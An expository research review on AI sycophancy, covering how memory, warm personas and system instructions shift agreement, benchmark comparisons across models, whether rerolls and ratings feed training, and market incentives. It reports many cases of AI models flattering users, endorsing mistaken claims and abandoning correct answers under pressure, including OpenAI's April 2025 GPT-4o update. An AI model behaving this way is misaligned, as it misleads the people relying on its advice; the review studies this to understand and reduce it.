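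Adding a memory profile made from a student's chats raised sycophancy by an estimated 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full chats instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the chats didn't, and the researchers think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, a company could reduce sycophancy by changing the instruction while keeping the memory.

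Of the other two models, Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with the full chats but didn't change significantly with the memory profile. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so the effect isn't inevitable.

These results are also relevant to model switching, because a reroll normally keeps the assistant's memory of the user, while another company's model may start with none. The new model could be more critical at first and become more agreeable as it learns about her. If she compares the two models' answers to one question, she could conclude that one is more candid when the difference comes from what each has stored about her.

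### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the assistant's own character. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving the content, trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested those models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

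The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 12.1 points when the user expressed an emotion as well. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

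Retraining itself can damage a model, whatever the new style. To check this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold versions ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate. Differences in reply length explained little of the gap either, which leaves warmth as the most likely cause.

But the researchers made the rewritten replies warmer with validating language, as well as empathy, informal language and words like "we". A model trained to validate people may well learn to validate their mistakes, so the experiment can't show that a friendly tone alone would have done the same damage. Rewriting the replies with empathy but no validation would test that better.

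Ibrahim and colleagues also tested putting the warmth instructions in the context instead of retraining the model. This is much closer to what happens when a user picks a persona, which doesn't usually involve retraining. Accuracy fell less than it did with retraining, and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest losses, 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at being kind without agreeing.

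### Instructions that combine warmth and honesty

More recently, Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same benchmark scenarios with different instructions. The ordinary instructions, which resembled those of a consumer app, described a warm, witty "AI friend" who validates feelings but avoids groundless flattery. A second set called for a neutral tone and strict attention to evidence, and told the assistant to keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it.

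The strict instructions reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, by 24 to 57 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% of conversations to 7.4%. However, the model also became much colder. On a separate set of 110 scenarios about how assistants respond to people's feelings, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, because it ignored or misrepresented what users had shared.

The strict instructions were long, so the researchers also tested a 60-word version on fewer scenarios. It told the assistant not to flatter or reassure unless the facts justified it, and to hold its position under pressure. The failure rate fell from 75% to 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 56% to 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A short anti-flattery prompt, like those some Reddit users write, may therefore provide a good part of the benefit.

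A third set of instructions kept the strict rules about evidence and pressure but used a friendly tone and acknowledged people's feelings. This is close to the warm but firm persona that Naveed and Fain's experiment lacked. Across four models, sycophancy was 5 to 18 points higher than with the strict, neutral version, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of warmth. But the friendly version still cut sycophancy by about half or more compared with the ordinary instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 24.9% of conversations and GPT-6 Astra 8.2%, and none of the four models handled feelings worse than before.

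The researchers tuned the third version against their own scoring rules, so it may do worse elsewhere. Its results are still good evidence that a friendly persona doesn't have to be sycophantic. None of these is a preset from a real app, so the figures can't show whether ChatGPT's Friendly style behaves more like the first set or the third.

### Moving to another model

The table compares models on the same benchmark by the share of conversations each failed in September 2026. "Sycophantic" covers the 390 scenarios about holding to the evidence, and "cold" covers the 110 about responding to feelings.

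| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary instructions | Sycophantic, strict instructions | Cold, ordinary instructions | Cold, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
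| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

With ordinary instructions, the most sycophantic model failed more than twice as often as the least. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so models next to each other in the table may not really differ, but the most and least sycophantic models clearly do. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally firm, but Grok was cold far more often, so firmness and coldness don't have to go together.

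The instructions affected sycophancy at least as much as the model did. Every model was less sycophantic with the strict instructions than Grok 4.6 was with the ordinary ones. Each app adds its own instructions, so a user who switches apps can't predict from a model's score how agreeable the new assistant will be.

ChatGPT subscribers can switch from GPT-6 Astra back to the older GPT-5.6 Sol within the app. Sol failed about twice as often as Astra, so subscribers who switch might get noticeably more agreement, though ChatGPT's own instructions could narrow or widen the gap.

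The absolute rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. When the researchers chose between two versions of a scenario, they kept, where possible, one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This made the benchmark harder and may have made DeepSeek look worse relative to the other models. The ranking may also have changed since September, because newer versions such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out.

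Most failures in this benchmark came after several rounds of pressure, whereas the baker will probably paste a single message into another model. But models also differ widely on single messages. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of SycoDrift messages when given no added profile or conversation. On Jain and colleagues' dilemmas, rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

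No single score identifies the most agreeable model for every purpose. Huang and Zhang compared how models reacted when a user stated the opposite opinion and when the user disputed the answer without offering another. The models' rankings in the two cases were almost unrelated. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 points, but a mild dispute moved them by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22.

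A changed answer can also be an improvement. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected its own mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. A score that counted only changed answers would not distinguish between the two, although the first model would be much more useful to a user.

Switching models at random would make little difference to agreement overall, even though the models differ widely. Suppose equal numbers of people use each of the eight models in the table with ordinary instructions, and everyone who has an honest conversation moves to one of the other seven at random. Because honest conversations are more common on the firmer models, these people would leave models with an average failure rate of 44% and move to models with an average of 48%. Switching increases agreement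 much more when people know which models are agreeable, or keep trying models until one agrees.

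## Whether rerolls and ratings reach training, and what they teach

A discarded answer can change a later model only if a company records the reroll and uses the record. The companion app Chai did both on a large scale. Meta also logs rerolls, but has written mostly about why such signals are risky. OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback involved ratings. It is harder to establish what rerolls and ratings teach a model about disagreement, partly because models are often already quite sycophantic before preference training.

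### How Chai used rerolls

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted an easy way to learn which replies users found engaging. They labelled rerolled replies 0 and all others 1, assuming that a rerolled reply was unsatisfactory and any other reply was reasonable. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the conversation continued.

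Rerolls were an attractive signal because there were so many of them. According to a blog post by Chai Research, the company behind the app, Chai served over 70 million replies a day. Users rerolled about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. That is about 14 million rerolls a day, or 20 for every star rating.

Chai trained a small reward model to predict these labels and left the chatbot itself unchanged. For each message, the chatbot generated several replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. In live tests, this method, called best-of-N selection, lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention (the share of new users who sent a message on day 30) by more than 30%. The version with the best retention combined rerolls with a label for ended conversations, so its gain can't be attributed to rerolls alone.

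The third premise therefore held for Chai in a slightly different form. Chai counted the discarded reply as bad rather than pairing it with the kept one, and it used that record to change what people saw. These results are old and come from a 6-billion-parameter model in a role-play app, and Chai measured engagement rather than accuracy.

The same method could have a large effect on an assistant that gives advice. Suppose, as before, that users reroll half of challenges and a tenth of agreements. A reward model that learned only this difference would score every agreement above every challenge. If the assistant generated four answers to the baker, each with a 20% chance of agreeing with her, she would see an agreement 59% of the time, because only one of the four would need to agree. The result would be the same if users rerolled 11% of challenges and 10% of agreements, because best-of-N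 selection uses only the order of the scores. In practice, length and style also affect the scores, and they would probably outweigh a difference that small.

A baker who rerolls by hand at least reads the arithmetic before she discards it, but with this kind of selection she would never see the three rejected answers.

If the baker reads the arithmetic, closes the app and leaves her price alone, the assistant has done its job well, but Chai's label for ended conversations would count its answer as a failure.

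### Why Meta kept user signals at a distance

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper mentions regenerating a response among the user behaviours that indicate how a chat is going. But its table of tested signals has only five entries: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It is therefore unclear whether Meta trained anything on rerolls.

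Meta's main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses. Meta used only two of the five user signals, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because a model could score highly on them without improving.

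The researchers report that users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. This taught the predictor to reward flattery, which the researchers compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could predict ratings well just by recognising the activity.

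Rerolls would avoid some of these flaws. A reroll comes right after the response it rejects, and the discarded and kept responses follow the same conversation, so the activity and the user's earlier mood can't explain why the user preferred one to the other. Rerolls would still reflect a preference for agreement, though, because one response can agree with the user more than the other.

Meta over-optimised version 12 of its model. The new version's win rate, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7% on conversations from users, above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. When Meta tested the model on real users, the share of people who engaged with it barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The model also used far more emojis than before. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

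Meta caught this failure because version 12 was bad for engagement. A sycophantic model that people enjoyed would have passed the same test. None of the response measures that Nie and colleagues report shows whether a character corrects a user who is wrong. Between the first version and the last, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. These changes may have made the characters better company, but the figures would look much the same if the characters had also stopped raising fair objections.

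### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o failure of April 2025 is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a company. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update combined several changes, including the thumbs-based reward described earlier and new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy.

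The combined model then did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the model.

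The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI used user approval first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. The evidence for the second role is stronger. OpenAI describes its explanation of the training failure as an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal. But it says plainly that it released the model because users liked it. A company can therefore make the same mistake without training on user feedback.

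OpenAI doesn't define "usage patterns", which could include rerolls, so we can't tell from this case whether rerolls played a part. User feedback was still useful, since it was part of the evidence that persuaded the company to withdraw the model. The small test and the full release gave opposite impressions, perhaps because flattery becomes less pleasant with repetition.

### Whether noisy feedback can teach anything

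User feedback is often a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models to favour responses that users had praised in chat logs and avoid those they had complained about. When trained on logs from Chatbot Arena, one model scored the same as before on a set of short questions, but its score on a set of harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The other model improved on both sets, though only slightly on the harder one.

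Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the rejected responses, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained the two smaller models on the results. Showing it the complaint usually helped the smaller models on short questions but made them worse on the harder ones every time, even though complaints that explain what went wrong should be more useful. A reroll contains even less information than these complaints, since the user gives no reason.

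Some Chatbot Arena users praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. A company that trained on this praise would teach its model to go along with such requests.

However, noise consists of individual whims that cancel out across enough people, whereas bias is a leaning that many people share. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a single randomly chosen judgement for each pair. The two models scored 70.9% and 71.0% on a test set of unanimous judgements, so random disagreement between annotators had not visibly reduced accuracy.

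So it is risky to assume that rerolls are harmless just because most have nothing to do with disagreement. Rerolls for a shorter answer or a better joke would mostly add noise to what a reward model learns about agreement. If the rest consistently favored either agreement or disagreement, a company with 14 million rerolls a day would have more than enough data for the model to learn that preference.

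Different signals also teach different behaviour. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to predict how people would react to a reply. For each test conversation, they generated 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the best predicted reaction.

| How the reply was chosen | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
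|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Person likely to reply at all | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Person likely to reply joyfully, in at least five words | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting messages likely to get any reply from users made the chatbot more provocative, possibly because people answer back when something annoys them. A company that optimises for engagement may therefore get a quarrelsome assistant rather than an agreeable one. Neither is the same as an assistant that disagrees when the evidence supports it. Pang and colleagues point out that reducing controversial messages could also prevent discussion of serious matters.

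Rerolls probably resemble the joy signal more than the reply signal. A user who rerolls has rejected the message, whatever the reason, while the reply signal counts any reply as a success, even one from a user provoked into arguing.

### What preference pairs reward

Several companies have published data on which responses people prefer, so researchers can at least check what those preferences favour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic each response was. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature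 changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction and to a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower about 45% of the time. The test somewhat favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing. Even so, an assistant that tells the baker only that her profit will fall is probably at a much greater disadvantage than one that shows her the calculation.

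Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to defer to a wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began.

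The newer analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues takes into account whether the user was right. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
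| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

The response that agreed with the user often won when the user's claim was valid. A reward model trained mostly on such cases may still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with the baker's mistaken claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, though they audited the datasets without training a model on them.

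When a claim had higher stakes, the paid crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF preferred agreement less, while Chatbot Arena's visitors, who were judging answers to their own questions, preferred it more. People who reroll also judge answers to their own questions, so their choices may be least reliable on the decisions that matter most to them. However, the datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of judging one's own question.

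Community Alignment's small gaps suggest that a strong preference for agreement is not inevitable. But the project was designed to capture diverse values, so its annotators may have approached the task as judges rather than customers, which someone pressing retry is unlikely to do.

### When an AI judge does the choosing

Companies can also train models on the judgements of another AI, so a model can learn to agree with users even if no user preferred agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each. Although their request didn't mention sycophancy, some of the instructions rewarded it. For example, those for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections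 even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, researchers trained one copy of the model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, and those trained on the opposites with 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. A model trained with neutral instructions did so with 37.9%, so emphasising these values added only about 2 points.

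That is a small effect for values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. For 20 values picked at random, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. But the average gap for the chosen values had risen from 1.66 points at step 500 and was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at almost 6 points. Replacing users' clicks with an AI judge would avoid one source of bias, but a carelessly worded instruction could introduce another.

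### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

If models are already sycophantic before they learn from anyone's preferences, rerolls may matter less than the erosion argument assumes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. It measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues, and how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. It also measured sycophancy in advice, including how often a model validates the user or accepts a doubtful assumption.

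| Measure and model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
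| Sides with opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophantic advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Sycophantic advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Sycophantic advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. By contrast, sycophancy in advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check and doesn't use anyone's preferences.

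Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly different datasets produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data produced it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all used for fine-tuning, and datasets involving personas tended to score higher than others. Preferred responses produced the pattern more strongly than rejected ones, so the preference data may also have contributed. These scores show only that a dataset is associated with the pattern, not that training on it made the model sycophantic.

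The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. They distinguished between sycophancy when the user's message already contained a claim about the answer and sycophancy when the user objected after the model had answered.

Every base model already gave some weight to claims in the message, and gave more when they came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly kept this ranking and often widened the gap. When the user merely doubted a correct answer, base models usually kept it, but every later version abandoned it more often than its base model did. This increase had already begun by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered the rate in Tülu 3 and raised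 it in OLMo 2.

The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers, which seems to conflict with the other paper's results. The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' simulated users gave reasons and citations, while the simplest objection in the other experiment gave no reason and named no other answer. Both papers tested the base model of Llama 3.1, from which Tülu 3 was built. It usually kept its answer after the simplest objection, but switched about half the time when the user named another answer.

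The first behaviour matters more for rerolls, because a reroll repeats the user's original message and adds no objection. Yao and colleagues measure it with two quantities, both in log-odds. The *lead* is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the suggested one before the suggestion, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model's most likely answer changes to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

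Suppose the assistant can either endorse the price cut or warn against it, and the warning leads by 3 in log-odds when a stranger proposes the plan. The chance of an endorsement is then about 5%. If the baker's enthusiasm cuts that lead to 1, the warning is still the more likely answer, so a test that checks only whether the most likely answer changed would miss the effect. But the chance of an endorsement on each try rises to 27%, and her chance of getting at least one in three tries rises from 14% to 61%.

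Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger. A larger lead gives some protection against rerolls, because a suggestion has to overcome it, but it protects wrong answers as much as right ones.

### Why open models can't settle the question

These studies are good evidence that a company could remove every reroll from its training data and still have a sycophantic assistant, but much weaker evidence that adding rerolls would do no harm. The developers of these open models didn't train them on live feedback from people rerolling answers to their own questions. If the preference data they used had little or no bias towards agreement, one would expect a small average effect. Data with a 5 to 1 bias could have a very different effect.

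Small changes in the table can also hide a strong effect, because several models had little room left to become more sycophantic. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, which roughly doubled the odds of agreement, from 5.6:1 to 11.5:1. The same doubling would raise another model's agreement from 20% to 34%. This comparison is rough, since each percentage is an average over many different questions, but it suggests that 4.2 points is a poor guide to how much preference training could change a more honest model.

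Preferences may also have shaped the fine-tuning stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote a sizable share of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training. If users' choices had made a commercial model more agreeable, its examples could have made the open model more agreeable too. The open model would then appear to have learned sycophancy before it was trained on any preference data. As a first check, the researchers scored a dataset of human preferences in the same way, and it scored lower than both the open model's fine-tuning data and its preference data. That counts somewhat against the idea, but we can't tell from one dataset what the commercial models learned from.

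The open models also show the effect of only one pass through preference training, so they can't reveal the compounding effect described earlier.

Researchers could test this more directly by training several copies of the same fine-tuned model, one on annotators' preferences alone and the others on mixtures with different shares of real reroll pairs, and then asking every copy about mistaken plans like the baker's. The starting model should usually get such questions right, so that it has room to get worse. Researchers should also ask about sound plans, because otherwise a model that had learned to object to everything would look like a success. Companies that log rerolls could run this experiment now. Outside researchers could approximate it by building preference pairs with a known bias, such as 1.4 to 1 or 5 to 1, to learn how much damage each bias does, but they would still need the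 companies' logs to find out which bias is closest to the real one.

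## Whether competition for users rewards agreement

A company could gain by making its assistant more agreeable even if it never trained on rerolls. If people abandon assistants that challenge them, a company that chooses models by user retention will tend to choose agreeable ones. But bad advice can also drive people away, and the evidence is mixed on whether users want more flattery than they already get.

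### What honesty costs in lost users

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and 50 of them propose a mistaken plan in one week. A candid assistant challenges all 50 plans, and 5 of those users leave. An agreeable assistant endorses all 50, and 3 users later leave because the advice was bad. With these hypothetical figures, the company keeps two more users by agreeing.

The answer depends on how many people discover that the advice was bad. Three departures could mean that 20 of the 50 found out and 15% of those left. If 40 found out, the company would lose 6 users at the same rate, and honesty would be the better policy. The two policies break even when about 33 find out. The baker would see her profit fall, though she might blame the weather or a new rival. Someone who cuts off her sister on an assistant's advice may never learn that an apology would have worked.

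The length of the test also matters, because a challenge annoys people immediately, while a bad plan can take months to fail. Suppose 40 of the 50 find out, but only eight weeks after getting the advice, and new users replace those who leave.

| Length of test | Users lost by the candid assistant | Users lost by the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 60 | 24 |
| 48 weeks | 240 | 240 |
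| 104 weeks | 520 | 576 |

A company that tested both assistants for a month would choose the agreeable one, even though it eventually loses 6 users a week and the candid one loses 5. The test would have to run for most of a year before the candid assistant caught up.

A large company could easily detect differences this small, but a small company might never notice them. To have an 80% chance of telling 5 departures per 1,000 users from 3, a company would need about 16,000 users in each group. If another 20 per 1,000 left for unrelated reasons, it would need about 92,000 per group, still a tiny share of a billion users.

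The illustration leaves out people who stay because the assistant challenged them. If the arithmetic saves the baker £750 a month, she has a good reason to renew her subscription. Two such people among the 50 would cancel out the agreeable assistant's advantage.

It also assumes that people who leave can find an assistant they prefer. If every rival showed the baker the same arithmetic, she would gain nothing by switching. One popular agreeable assistant could therefore cause every other company to lose more users by being candid.

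### Whether people want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann measured demand for flattery directly. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed 10 of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, splitting money between savings and a stock fund, or deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on the task, they either used no chatbot or spent up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot's instructions imitated the style of ChatGPT. The sycophantic chatbot's instructions also told it to help people feel confident in their leaning. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the sycophantic one's.

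As described earlier, the ordinary chatbot still drew people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on these choices for 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. About 65% of all choices were for the same chatbot, and people chose the more sycophantic version again 1.5 percentage points less often. This last result is weaker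 evidence than the ratings because its *p*-value was below 0.10 but not below the usual 0.05 threshold.

These differences are too small to show that flattery drives people away. It's also unlikely that the extra flattery made people much more eager to return, since the margin of error on the last figure runs from about 3 points lower to almost no difference. The sycophantic version left people more confident in their subjective decisions than the ordinary one did, but this evidently didn't make them value the chatbot more.

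This may be compatible with the choice experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, even though just over half of people there picked the sycophantic chatbot. The alternatives in that experiment were a challenging chatbot and a neutral one whose replies were edited a second time to remove validation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with one that flattered more. People may like some validation but tire of it beyond a certain point. Competition would then discourage extreme flattery but still penalise an assistant that offered none. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also covered different subjects.

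Conlon and Schwardmann then looked for signs that companies' models had become more flattering over time. They sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

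This is good evidence against a continuing race towards flattery in the models themselves. Competition could still be harmful, because companies may already have reached the level of flattery that users like and stopped there. The comparison used the researchers' own instructions and only each model's first reply, so it could miss flattery that companies add through their apps' instructions or that builds up over a long conversation.

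The experiment's setting limits what it can show about competition. The participants were doing short, paid tasks, and few people have much pride at stake in how they split $3 with a stranger. They could ask only for the same chatbot or a different one, whose model and style they didn't know, rather than choose freely among rival assistants. They were also more eager to consult the AI on complex tasks and tasks with a right answer than on moral ones. Taking the user's side may matter more for keeping people who want help with a quarrel than for keeping people who want help with a tax bill, who may stay because the assistant is useful.

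### How users can discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their main result with a simple model of people who expect flattery. The assistant has an imperfect estimate of the truth and shifts what it tells each user towards that user's leaning. Users know roughly how large the shift usually is, so they subtract that amount. They then combine the result with their prior belief, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

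Suppose two bakers are considering the same price cut. One expects it to raise her monthly profit by £500, and the other expects it to lower hers by £500. The assistant's honest estimate is a fall of £200, but it shifts each answer £300 toward the baker's own view, telling the optimist to expect a £100 rise and the pessimist a £500 fall. Both bakers expect £300 of flattery, so both correctly work out that the assistant really expects a £200 fall. If each then averages that estimate with her own, the optimist expects a £150 rise and the pessimist a £350 fall, which halves the gap between them from £1,000 to £500.

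| Actual flattery | Flattery the bakers expect | Gap after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £300 | £500 |
| £500 | £300 | £700 |
| £300 | None | £800 |
| None | £300 | £200 |

The second row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to and drew them together less. The advice would push the bakers further apart than they started only if the flattery exceeded what they expected by more than £500. The third row shows naive users, who take the flattery at face value.

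The last row implies that a company that stops flattering its users could mislead them at first. If a newly candid assistant told the optimist that her profit would rise by £200, she would subtract the usual £300 and conclude that the real forecast was a £100 fall. Her beliefs would end up closer to the pessimist's, but only because she had misread the advice. The assistant would have to be candid for long enough, or obviously enough, for people to learn to stop correcting for flattery.

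Some evidence fits the idea that people learn to discount flattery. The ordinary chatbot drew people closer together by 0.26 standard deviations if they used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 if they used it less often. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and many people in the experiments described earlier saw sycophantic chatbots as objective, which is hard to reconcile with their discounting flattery accurately. The model also takes the assistant's flattery as given, so it can't explain how much flattery would result from competition.

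### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

The best-known case of users fighting to keep an agreeable model began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, with no transition period (Willison, 2025).

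Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. He said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" and admitted that it had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. A few days later, GPT-4o was back in the model menu by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported.

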